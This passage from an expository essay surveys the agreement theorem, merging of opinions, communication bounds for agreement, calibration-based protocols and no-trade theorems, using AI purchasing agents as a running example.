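But suppose A has a flaw that would have made it say 0.7 even after a bad report, B has a flaw that would have made it say 0.3 even after a good one, and both flaws are common knowledge. Neither flaw affected these answers, since each agent conditioned correctly on the report it read. Even so, neither agent can now infer anything about the other's report from the other's number. The agents have a common prior, neither has made a mistake, and their disagreement is common knowledge. The proof fails at its second step, because in the cell where A's report is bad, A's number isn't the probability of E given that cell.

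Lederman uses such cases to defend the Harsanyi doctrine against the objection that reasonable people often disagree openly. He replies that the usual argument for a common prior shows at most that rational agents have one, not that they know which one it is, let alone that this is common knowledge.

His objection matters more when the agents have greater distrust of each other's reasoning. If A and B had each given the other only a 5% chance of having the flaw, they would have moved to about 0.52 and 0.48 after exchanging numbers once. Two AI systems may doubt each other much more than that if their developers share little about how they test them.

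The theorem still holds for some agents that reason imperfectly. Bonanno and Nehring report Samet's result that agents unaware of their own ignorance still can't agree to disagree, as long as they never rule out the true state and always know what they know. Such an agent might respond correctly to an alarm but fail to conclude from silence that nothing is wrong. Geanakoplos (1989) went further and identified exactly which errors in processing information are compatible with the theorem.

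### How long it takes

The agreement theorem would be of little practical use if agents had to talk for a million years before agreeing. *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that the number of messages isn't the obstacle. Aaronson had initially suspected that the need for such long conversations might explain why honest, rational people disagree.

Suppose two agents with a common prior want their probabilities to be within ε of each other with a chance of at least 1 − δ. They can do this by taking turns to announce their current probabilities, and they need at most

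1 / (δε²)

messages. To get within 0.25 with a chance of at least 75%, they need no more than 64. To get within 0.1 with a chance of at least 90%, they need no more than 1,000. The limit is the same however much the agents know.

The proof tracks the square of an agent's probability, averaged over the prior. Learning something can't lower this average, because information spreads an agent's possible probabilities further apart. An agent that always says 0.5 has an average square of 0.25, while one that is equally likely to say 0 or 1 has an average square of 0.5. As long as the probability that the agents differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so this probability must fall below δ within 1/(δε²) messages.

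The messages can also be very short. An agent can say only whether its probability is higher than, lower than or close to the estimate of an outsider who has the same prior and has heard the conversation so far. The number of messages is still at most a constant times 1/(δε²), though Aaronson's constant is 3,072. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds of this type to agents discussing several quantities at once.

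The chance of success, however, is calculated from the agents' common prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the agents may be in a situation where they don't agree and to which both gave almost no chance. Calculating the probabilities is also hard. Aaronson gives a method for agents with limited computing power but says it isn't practical, because the time it takes is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already a billion when both δ and ε are 0.1.

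The agreement may not last, either. Agents can be close for many rounds and then disagree sharply after one more message. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs cases in which the number of steps to lasting agreement grows in proportion to the number of possible observations for each agent, while the number of bits needed to name an observation grows only with the logarithm of that number. It also finds that agreement becomes less reliable as the information is split among more agents. Two AI systems that are able and willing to share their evidence may therefore do better to send it than to trade probabilities.

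### How much of the prior the agents have to share

The proof uses the common prior only once, in the last step, to give both agents the same probability for E given M. They don't need to agree about how likely M was. Suppose A thought the audit report was 90% likely to be clean and B thought it was only 20% likely, but both thought that a supplier with a clean report was 80% likely to be reliable. They have different priors, but once both have read the report and seen that it is clean, they agree about the supplier.

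Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, turn this observation into a theorem that does not assume a common prior. They describe an agent by a family of probability distributions, one for each piece of information it might condition on, with a rule that keeps the family consistent. Instead of a common prior, they assume "local consistency", which in the simple setting used here means that the two agents have the same probabilities conditional on M.

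In one example there are four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Alice's prior is split equally between *a* and *b*, and Bob's equally between *c* and *d*, so each is certain of something the other gives probability zero. But if Bob learned that the state was *a* or *b*, he too would consider the two equally likely. When the state is *a*, both agents know that it is *a* or *b*, and both give *a* a probability of 1/2 despite their completely different priors.

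This doesn't help the two original purchasing agents, because they assign different probabilities given the clean report. It does help when priors differ only about things that have since become common knowledge. It also gives a designer less to check, because two systems' priors need to match only conditional on what is common knowledge between them.

Yang and Brandenburger also show that a common prior may not be enough to ensure agreement when agents learn something they had thought impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob are both certain that the state is d, but it is actually b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes certain that it is b, while Bob learns only that it isn't d and becomes certain that it is c. Each can be certain of the other's opinion, yet Alice gives b a probability of 1 and Bob gives it 0. Their common prior gave d a probability of 1, so it doesn't determine what they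 should believe once d is ruled out. To exclude such cases, the theorem adds a condition that treats whatever an agent is certain of as part of its information. It also requires agents to be certain of their own probabilities.

In other recent work, Pacuit and Yang keep the common prior but replace probabilities with "plausibility measures", a broad class that includes several ways of ranking possibilities without ordinary probabilities. They find that a bound like 1 − p still holds if the measures have something resembling addition and averaging, along with either a form of multiplication or some extra conditions on how beliefs compare. So the theorem doesn't require agents to be strictly Bayesian, but they still need a common prior.

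García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa (2026), in *The Quantum Agreement Theorem*, ask whether the agreement theorem holds for two observers who measure parts of a quantum system. It holds if their measurements, and any measurement of the property they are estimating, can be made in any order without changing the results. Otherwise, the observers can have common certainty that they disagree. Storing the outcomes in a classical register restores agreement, so this exception shouldn't affect AI systems that keep their evidence in ordinary computer memory.

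### Is persistent disagreement dishonest?

People disagree all the time, and usually know it. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that this reflects badly on those who disagree. They think the theorem holds up against most of the obvious excuses for disagreeing. For example, people needn't be certain that the other person is honest or heard them correctly, because such doubts, if small, justify only small differences of opinion.

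When two Bayesians with a common prior exchange opinions, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than the one they have just stated themselves. Aaronson gives the example of Bob, who thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, who tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, not the 10% or 15% he might move to out of politeness. In real arguments, by contrast, each person can usually predict that the other will stay on the same side as before.

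Cowen and Hanson accept that different priors could explain all this. Because it is controversial which differences in priors are rational, they ask whether people live up to their own standards. They attribute most disagreement to people's prior belief that they reason better than others, a kind of self-flattery that people criticise in others. Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest because people violate their own standards, usually without noticing because they deceive themselves. They don't mean that people lie about their opinions.

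They calculate that even if only one person in ten thousand were free of this fault, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of people should no longer have dishonest disagreements with each other. They know of no such pairs, apart from possible cases such as cults, which have another explanation.

This is quite a good argument against people who think they are smarter than everyone else for no particular reason. It is less convincing as an account of disagreement in general. Someone can object to self-serving opinions without accepting that everyone must have the same prior, and two people can have different priors without either prior being self-serving. Cowen and Hanson allow for some honest disagreements of this kind. Lederman's cases offer another way to avoid the argument's conclusion, because they involve people who share a prior and reason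 correctly but still disagree.

The argument is even weaker for A and B, since nothing in the example suggests that either agent thinks it is the better reasoner. If A can predict that B's next number will again be lower than its own, at least one premise of the theorem has failed, but A can't tell from the prediction alone whether the cause is a different prior, a flaw in B's updating or an attempt by B to mislead A.

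## Whether evidence and conversation bring different priors together

A difference in priors may stop mattering as evidence builds up. After one clean audit report, A put the probability that the supplier was reliable at 0.80, and B put it at 0.31. After five independent clean reports, A would be at 0.999 and B at 0.991. A's odds would still be nine times B's, but the difference would change few decisions about an order.

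This is an easy case, because A and B agree about how to read a report and there are plenty of reports to read.

### When opinions merge

In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a general condition under which the forecasts of agents with different priors merge. Suppose agents A and B watch the same endless sequence of observations, such as whether each delivery arrives on time, and update by Bayes' rule. If B gives positive probability to every event to which A gives positive probability, then A gives probability 1 to their forecasts merging. This means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event about future deliveries shrinks to zero as they observe more. If the condition also holds the other way round, B gives probability 1 to merging too.

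For example, suppose A starts as if it had seen nine on-time deliveries and one late one, and B as if it had seen one on-time delivery and nine late ones. A's first forecast is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. After n deliveries, k of them on time, A's forecast is (9 + k)/(10 + n) and B's is (1 + k)/(10 + n), so the forecasts differ by 8/(10 + n). The gap is 0.1 after 70 deliveries and 0.01 after 790.

The condition is strict because it also covers events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. Suppose A is sure that each delivery has a 60% chance of being on time, independently of the others, and B is sure that the chance is 50%. Both give every finite run of deliveries a positive probability. But A is certain that 60% will be on time in the long run, and B gives that a probability of zero. No number of deliveries will change either forecast.

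The theorem also gives no general rate of merging. A's certainty comes from A's own prior, so merging is not guaranteed if the deliveries follow a pattern that both agents had ruled out.

### Learning to predict another learner

Deliveries don't depend on anyone's forecast of them, but the behaviour of other agents often does. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer extended the idea of merging to this case in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Players meet in the same game over and over. Each knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the strategies the others might be using, and always does what is best given its current beliefs. Suppose each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability. Then the players learn to predict each other, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing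 its strategy alone. Their priors can otherwise be as different as one likes. (A weaker condition, like the one in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, is enough.)

Finding priors that meet this condition for all the players at once is hard. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which both players' priors meet it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in that round, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each thinks the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until its opponent defects, and then defect forever. Each player's best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, which is a strategy of the same kind. So each player ends up using a strategy that the other considered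 possible.

This no longer holds if "tit for tat" is added to the list of possible strategies. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Once both players have defected, a player whose opponent is probably playing tit for tat may do best to cooperate once, so that the opponent starts cooperating again, but no strategy on the list does that.

This problem is general because, as Leike and colleagues write, a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other. If agents A and B each try to predict the other by running its program, A simulates B simulating A, and so on, and neither finishes. After Kalai and Lehrer's paper, several impossibility results showed that certain attractive conditions on the players' beliefs can't all hold together.

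Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, an idea from *Reflective Oracles* (2015). This is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?", even about programs that use the oracle themselves. A program could query the oracle about itself, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle handles such a program by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and at exactly 50% either answer is allowed.

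When all the agents can consult the same oracle, the class of strategies they can compute with it includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole class. An agent whose prior covers the class therefore has a grain of truth, even when it faces other equally capable Bayesian agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) supply a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say that the 2016 paper, which two of them also worked on, did not state or prove a solution fully correctly.

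No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate it ever more closely without knowing how close it has come. The agents must also share the oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a commonly known solution to the agents' circular beliefs about each other. The agents no longer need a common prior, but two developers working separately would still have to agree on an oracle or an approximation to one.

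Even a grain of truth isn't always enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. Leike and colleagues construct priors with which the first player repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever while the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time, though it could win every round by showing the opposite of the pattern. It doesn't try because its prior gives a very high probability to getting nothing ever again if it deviates. The first player has a similar belief. The players therefore never collect the evidence that would correct their priors, even though neither prior rules out the truth.

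The proposed remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to learn, and if all the agents do it, the probability that each is playing close to its best response tends to 1. The agents may still be wrong about what would have happened in situations they never reach.

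### The same evidence, read differently

Another weakness of the usual convergence results is that they assume agents know how likely each signal is in each state, as A and B know that 40% of reliable suppliers get a clean report. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz, shows that even a very small doubt about these probabilities can leave two agents with substantially different opinions after infinitely many signals.

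Suppose an inspector tests an endless series of the supplier's parts, and both agents see every result. A expects about 80% of parts to pass if the supplier is reliable and 20% if it isn't. B expects about 60% and 40%. Each allows a slight chance that the true rates differ from the ones it expects. For B, the chance of a different pass rate falls with the square of its distance from the expected one, so a rate 40 points away is a quarter as likely as one 20 points away.

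In the long run, 80% of parts pass. A expected this rate from a reliable supplier, so A becomes practically certain that the supplier is reliable. B is surprised either way, because the rate is 20 points above what it expected from a reliable supplier and 40 points above what it expected from an unreliable one. The result is therefore four times as likely if the supplier is reliable, and B's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 0.31. Endless inspections have moved B no further than a single clean report did. More inspections won't help, because B already knows the pass rate.

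Making B more confident in its expectations doesn't help either. If B thought surprises of every size were a thousand times rarer, the ratio would still be four to one. The ratio depends on how fast the probability falls as surprises get larger. If B's doubts had followed a narrow bell curve, a 40-point surprise would have been vastly less likely than a 20-point one, and B would have ended up almost as certain as A.

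This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. Both agents now forecast that 80% of future parts will pass, so their opinions about inspections have merged. They still disagree about whether the supplier is reliable, which no inspection directly reveals. To settle that, they would need to observe something whose connection to reliability they agree on.

### How much talking it takes

Instead of waiting for evidence, the agents could talk. Aaronson's bound on the length of such a conversation assumes a common prior. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) tries to remove that assumption.

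The set-up has N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives. Each objective is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on which of D states is the true one, and each agent has its own prior over the states. The agents exchange messages, such as their current estimates of the objectives. They have finished when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates are within ε of each other with a probability of more than 1 − δ. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is a constant times

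MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

For two agents and one objective, this bound is a constant times D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states. Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on D. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but a problem described by twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million states, so D is the larger term.

The term with D comes from constructing a common prior along the way. An informative message lets some agent tell apart states that it couldn't before, which splits a cell of its partition and increases the total number of cells across all agents. Nayebi uses a result by Hellman and Samet that once this total reaches (N − 1)D plus the number of cells in the agents' common-knowledge partition, some common prior always fits their posteriors.

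In the four-state example from the discussion of what beliefs can reveal, A can't tell state 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and B can't tell 2 from 3. A has two cells, B has three, and the common-knowledge partition has one, so the condition holds (2 + 3 = 4 + 1). Suppose A considers states 1 and 2 equally likely, and also 3 and 4, while B considers state 2 three times as likely as state 3. The prior that fits them both gives the four states probabilities of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Both agents can adopt it without changing their current opinions, and then follow Aaronson's procedure. Since no agent can have more than D cells, about ND splits are enough. Each split takes at most about N messages, which gives the N²D in the bound.

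One step in this argument fails for some agents, including A and B. Nayebi assumes that as long as the agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message that splits a cell. But once A and B have both read the clean report, only two states are left, and each agent has a single cell containing both. That makes two cells in total, and this assumption requires three. A says 0.80 and B says 0.31, but each would have given the same number in either state, so neither learns anything and no cell splits. Two agents can satisfy the assumption only if their pooled evidence would identify the state exactly. The upper bound is therefore best read as applying to such agents, and it doesn't show that conversation can remove a pure difference in priors.

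For some problems, agents must exchange at least a constant times MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method of communication they use. In the proof, each agent holds a private number and the objective depends on their sum, so every pair has to exchange enough bits to estimate the sum to within ε. The agents in this proof have a common prior, so agreement can require this much communication even when priors don't differ.

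Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds a lower bound in which the priors do matter. It covers methods that construct a common prior in roughly the way described, and in which no single bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. In the worst case, these need at least a constant times

MN² (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν is Hellman's distance between the priors. With a million states and a distance of 0.1, Dν is 100,000, while log(1/ε) is only about 3 when ε is 0.1 (using logarithms to base 2).

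Real agents also need time to compute. For agents that estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi's bound on the time is exponential in D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and ε and δ both set to 1/2, the bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so there may be much faster ones. But no procedure based on this kind of sampling can always avoid exponential time, because two priors might differ only about a state so rare that the samples almost never include it.

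Nayebi concludes that people and AI systems should try to agree on a small set of objectives rather than on everything, and should concentrate on the states in which a mistake would be most dangerous. The lower bounds support at least the first part of this advice, since the communication required grows in proportion to the number of objectives, whatever the agents' priors are.

### A track record instead of a prior

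*Tractable Agreement Protocols* doesn't assume that the agents have priors at all. Two agents face a long series of cases, one per day. Each sees its own information about the day's case, and they take turns announcing predictions until the predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome. The cases can arise in any way, and an adversary may even choose them.

Instead of Bayesian rationality, the protocol requires a form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. "Conversation calibration" requires this separately for each prediction the other agent has just made. Take all the days on which A said 0.8 and B replied 0.3. If B is conversation-calibrated, the supplier turned out to be reliable on 30% of them. (The full definition groups similar predictions together and allows for small errors.)

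This is enough to make long disagreements rare. On the days just described, the average squared error of B's predictions is 0.5² = 0.25 lower than that of A's. More generally, if the agents are still more than ε apart on at least a fraction δ of all days, the latest round must have reduced the average squared error over all days by at least about ε²δ. That average starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most about 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound but requires no assumption about priors.

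A fairly simple algorithm can make any existing model conversation-calibrated by adjusting its replies as outcomes come in, but the guarantee may require a number of days proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. This might be acceptable for a system that makes millions of small predictions an hour, but not for one that chooses a few suppliers a year.

The protocol also doesn't let A and B agree while keeping their original opinions. If only 31% of suppliers with clean reports turn out to be reliable, A has to stop predicting 0.80. A Bayesian with a correct prior is calibrated automatically, but one with a wrong prior may not be. The shared record of outcomes replaces the common prior in Aaronson's proof, which is an improvement because the agents can check a record.

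In another version, the agents announce only the action they recommend, and stop when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best. This takes about 1/(εδ) rounds, however many possible outcomes there are. But both agents must judge actions by the same known utility function, so this version doesn't cover two purchasing agents whose companies would lose different amounts if the supplier failed. Both versions also assume that the agents report honestly.

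As the bolt and nut example showed, agents can agree without having used all their information. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows when the predictions they agree on are still about as good as those they could have made by pooling their data. The paper uses a stronger calibration condition. On the days when A predicted 0.8 and B replied 0.3, B's predictions must be at least as accurate as those of any rule that uses B's data and belongs to a chosen class, such as linear formulas.

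The second condition is that whenever some rule that uses both agents' data predicts better than a constant guess, some rule that uses only one agent's data also does, if only slightly. When both conditions hold, the final predictions are in the long run about as accurate as the best rule in the joint class, even though neither agent sees the other's data.

Linear formulas satisfy this requirement. Suppose the share of faulty parts depends on staff turnover, which A can see, and the age of the machines, which B can see. If a weighted sum of the two beats a constant guess, at least one of them must be of some use by itself. The example of the bolt and the nut doesn't satisfy the requirement. Collina and colleagues prove that their method needs it. They also show that the back-and-forth is sometimes essential, with an example in which no way of combining the agents' separate predictions is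 as accurate as the best joint rule.

### When the decision comes first

If the order is due on Friday, A and B can't wait for an endless sequence of deliveries or a billion similar cases. They may never face this decision again, and will learn its outcome only after making it. Until then, each will judge any joint plan by its own probability.

Each also expects new evidence to move the other's probability toward its own. Suppose a second audit report is due, as informative as the first. A expects the report to raise B's probability, on average, from 0.31 to about 0.37, while B expects it to lower A's from 0.80 to about 0.77. If they had a common prior and had openly announced their probabilities, neither could predict which way the other's would move.

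They could agree to order if the second report is clean and not otherwise. But A puts the chance of a clean report at 34% and B puts it at 19%, so they disagree about how likely this plan is to lead to an order. A clean report would also raise B's probability only to 0.64, which may not be enough if B's company has ten times as much to lose as to gain.

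## Why a common prior rules out betting, and what happens without one

After the clean report, A gives the supplier an 80% chance of being reliable and B gives it 31%. They can bet on this disagreement. Suppose B sells A a ticket for $0.55 that pays $1 if the supplier is reliable. A expects to gain 0.80 − 0.55 = 25 cents, and B expects to gain 0.55 − 0.31 = 24 cents. Both expect to profit, even though the bet only transfers money between them.

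If A and B had a common prior, they couldn't both openly expect to profit from this ticket, however different their evidence was. The proof is similar to that of the agreement theorem and covers trade as well as bets.

### Why agents with a common prior don't bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, start with a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. It seems obvious that the trader should use it to speculate. But whoever takes the other side of the deal may have a private report too. Milgrom and Stokey proved that private information gives nobody a reason to trade under these conditions:

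- The traders start from an ex ante Pareto-optimal allocation, so before anyone learned anything, no trade could have helped one of them without hurting another.
- They have a common prior.
- They are risk-averse, or at least don't enjoy risk.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that all of them find it acceptable.

Any trade the traders agree on then leaves each of them as well off, by its own estimate, as not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

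To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that everyone finds some trade acceptable. Let M again be the smallest event that is common knowledge. M consists of whole cells of each trader's partition, and in every one of those cells the trader expects to do at least as well by trading as by not trading. Now go back to the time before anyone had learned anything, and imagine a contract to make this trade if M happens and do nothing otherwise. A trader's expected gain from the contract is a weighted average of its expected gains in the cells of M, so it is at least zero. If any trader expected a strict gain, the contract would have been an improvement ex ante, but the traders started from an allocation that nothing could improve. (Someone who strictly dislikes risk and is indifferent between a trade and nothing would prefer half the trade, so that case leads to the same contradiction.)

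Each trader can do this averaging with its own prior, so the common prior matters mainly for the first condition. If the traders have the same prior and nobody has a risk to insure, making no bets is already Pareto-optimal. For A and B it isn't, because with priors of 0.5 and 0.1 they would have wanted to bet before the report arrived.

Milgrom and Stokey assume only "concordant" beliefs, a weaker condition than a common prior. Traders may disagree about how likely the supplier is to be reliable, as long as they agree on how likely each piece of evidence is if it is reliable and if it isn't. A and B meet this condition for the audit report, so if they had already made all the bets they wanted, the report would give them no reason to bet again.

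For example, suppose each agent has $1,000 and would be as unhappy to see its money halved as happy to see it doubled. Before the report, A wants to buy as many tickets as B wants to sell at a price of 30 cents, and they trade 952 of them. After the clean report, the price rises to 63 cents, but neither wants to buy or sell another ticket. The report multiplied the odds implied by the price by four, from 3:7 to 12:7, and it multiplied each agent's own odds by the same factor.

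The condition about common knowledge is also important, as one of Milgrom and Stokey's examples shows. In supplier terms, an inspector grades a factory from 1 to 5, and two new agents, C and D, share this prior:

| Grade | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

C learns only whether the grade is 1–2, 3–4 or 5. D learns only whether it is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. They consider an even bet in which D pays C $1 if the factory is reliable and C pays D $1 if it isn't. The grade is 3, so C knows that it is 3 or 4, and D knows that it is 2 or 3. C gives reliability a probability of 2/3 and D gives it 1/3, so both want to bet. C has no reason to treat D's acceptance as bad news, because D would find the bet attractive at grade 4 as well as grade 3. D reasons in the same way about C.

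Each agent also needs to consider what the other's acceptance implies about the grade. At grade 1, D knows the grade and refuses. So if C sees 1–2 and D accepts, the grade must be 2, which is bad for C, so C should refuse. Likewise, C refuses at grade 5, so D should refuse when it sees 4–5. The bet is then possible only at grade 3, where the factory is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable and neither agent can expect to gain.

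Two automated traders that skipped this reasoning would make the bet at grades 2, 3 and 4, which is half the time, and would break even on average before any fees. One remedy is to have the agents talk first. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) shows that if two people share a prior and each other's partitions are common knowledge, discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. AI agents could hold such a discussion very quickly before each trade.

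Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, reaches a similar conclusion for a market in which gains and losses cancel out and nobody needs insurance. With a common prior, the traders' expected gains, given what the price reveals, must add up to zero. Nobody trades expecting a loss, so nobody can expect a gain. For speculation to occur, some traders must enjoy risk, have different priors, trade irrationally or regardless of the price, or use the market as insurance. A difference in priors is therefore only one possible explanation when two AI systems bet heavily against each other.

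If traders can't profit from information, it is odd that they gather it, and unclear how it gets into prices. Milgrom and Stokey acknowledge this puzzle and think that solving it requires a model of how prices form.

### From different priors to a bet

Conversely, in a model with finitely many states, if agents have no common prior, there is some bet that every agent expects to profit from in every state. Because this holds in every state, it is common knowledge. Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg proved this independently in the 1990s, and Samet's *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (1998) gives a very short geometric proof.

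A probability distribution over the states can be represented as a point in space. An agent has one posterior, and so one point, for each cell of its partition. Any weighted average of these posteriors is a prior that would have produced them, with the weights as the probabilities of the cells. The agent's possible priors therefore fill the shape whose corners are its posteriors. This shape is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

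A common prior is a point that belongs to both agents' shapes. If the shapes don't meet, a flat plane fits between them. The plane corresponds to a bet, which is a list of payoffs, one for each state, with a positive expected value at every point on the first agent's side and a negative one at every point on the second's. If the first agent receives these payoffs and the second pays them, both expect to gain, whatever they have learned.

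In the supplier case, only two states remain after the clean report, so the space is a line from 0 to 1. A's shape is the single point 0.80 and B's is 0.31. Any price between these points, such as 0.55, separates them.

Sometimes the bet has to be more complicated. In Gul's rain example, there is no uncertain event for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge, so they can't openly disagree about the value of a simple ticket. But they do openly disagree about the value of Bonanno and Nehring's asset, which is 0.11 to the first person and 0.12 to the second. If the first sells it to the second for 0.115, both expect to gain.

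Two agents can start with different priors and still have nothing to bet on later. If A and B disagreed only about how likely a report was to be clean, they could have bet on that beforehand, but not once they had both read it.

The converse also depends on exactly how a common prior is defined. Suppose A and B agree about the supplier after a clean report but not after a bad one. Under Samet's definition they have a common prior, which gives the clean report a probability of 1, and no bet looks good to both agents in every state. But they could still both accept a bet that takes effect only after a bad report. To rule this out too, Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, require a common prior that gives a positive probability to every event that could become common knowledge between the agents.

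*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996) gives another test for a common prior, one that doesn't involve bets. One agent states its expectation of some quantity, a second states its expectation of the first agent's answer, the first states its expectation of that, and so on. The answers always converge. If no event smaller than the full set of possible states can be common knowledge, the agents have a common prior exactly when, for every quantity, the limit doesn't depend on who starts. After the clean report, a chain that starts with A stays at 0.80, because B already knows A's number, while one that starts with B stays at 0.31.

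*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) shows that common priors are rare in one sense: for most ways of dividing information between two agents, arbitrarily small changes to their posteriors are enough to destroy a common prior. So if two AI systems were trained separately, there is probably some bet that both would want to take, though it might be very small if their priors are close.

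A and B's expected gains on a $1 ticket total 49 cents, whatever the price. If their probabilities were 0.80 and 0.79, the gains would total 1 cent, and a fee of 1 cent would stop the bet. People can often ignore such small differences because betting on them isn't worth the trouble. Agents that trade automatically at almost no cost might bet on them thousands of times a day.

### How large the bet can get

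If A and B care only about their expected winnings, their beliefs don't limit how much they will bet. If one ticket is worth 25 cents to A, a million tickets are worth $250,000.

Risk aversion limits how much A and B bet, but the limit can be high. Suppose again that each has $1,000 and the same attitude to risk as before, but they made no bets before the report. At 55 cents, A wants to buy about 1,010 tickets and B to sell about 979. If they trade 979, A risks $538 and B risks $441, so each stakes roughly half of what it has on a supplier it may never deal with again.

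Factors other than the agents' preferences also limit betting. A won't buy a million tickets from B unless B can pay out a million dollars. Someone must also be able to determine whether the supplier was reliable, which may be hard if no inspection reveals it directly. The companies that A and B act for can also cap their agents' stakes, which is probably the simplest precaution.

A cap on each trade is less useful against a middleman who can repeat the trade. Suppose a third agent buys a ticket from B for 35 cents and sells an identical one to A for 75 cents. B expects to gain 4 cents and A expects to gain 5. Each time, A and B together lose 40 cents to the middleman, whether or not the supplier is reliable.

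Hellman and Pintér prove a general version of this. If agents have no common prior, an outsider with any beliefs can find trades that it expects to profit from and that none of the agents expects to lose on. This is a particular danger for a company that runs both agents, because each agent might report that it was making good trades while the company as a whole paid the middleman 40 cents each time. It is harder to say whether bets like the original ticket make two separate companies better off, because that depends on how one judges gains that rest on incompatible beliefs.

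### Another prior, or better information?

This assumes that A knows B has no further evidence. In practice, A has to consider whether B is keen to sell because B knows something A doesn't. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris 1997) quotes a textbook example. Suppose you tell a room full of meteorologists that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95, and they all rush to bet with you. You would probably want to change your estimate, even if you didn't know what they knew.

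Morris's model has two agents whose different priors are common knowledge and who also have private evidence. To apply it to A and B, suppose that after the audit each runs its own independent test of the supplier, which gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. A score of *s* is *s*/(1 − *s*) times as likely if the supplier is reliable as if it isn't. Someone then offers them the 55-cent ticket, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

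If each considered only its own score, A would buy with any score above 0.23 and B would sell with any score below 0.73, so they would bet more than half the time. But B is more willing to sell when its score is low, so B's acceptance lowers A's estimate of what the bet is worth. A's acceptance likewise raises B's estimate. Once both allow for this, A buys only with a score above about 0.49 and B sells only with a score below about 0.49, and they bet less than a fifth of the time.

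They still bet only because A's odds before the tests are nine times B's. Morris finds that when scores are distributed like this, agents whose odds differ by a factor of four or less never bet at any price. If B had started at 0.25 instead of 0.1, the factor would be three. After the report, A would be at 0.80 and B at 0.57, and both would know that this gap came from their priors. But neither would bet, because each would worry about what the other's test had shown.

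A better price can make an agent less willing to bet. In another of Morris's examples, one agent gives an event a prior probability of 5/6 and the other gives it 1/2. Each gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right two times out of three. With a bad signal, the first agent will buy a $1 ticket for 70 cents but not for 60. At 70 cents, the second agent sells whichever signal it gets, so the first agent learns nothing from its willingness to sell. At 60 cents, the second agent sells only if its own signal is also bad, and in that case the ticket is worth about 56 cents to the first agent. An AI agent that buys whenever the price is below its own estimate would make the mistake of buying at 60 cents.

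Selection makes the problem worse for agents that deal with many others. If A offers to buy tickets from ten thousand agents, those that accept will include some that are merely pessimistic and some that know the supplier is about to close. The second group has an incentive to pose as the first, so A shouldn't give much weight to a counterpart's claim that it merely has a different prior. Better evidence would be records of how the counterpart was trained, or a history of bets in which it did no better than an agent with the same prior and no private information would have done.

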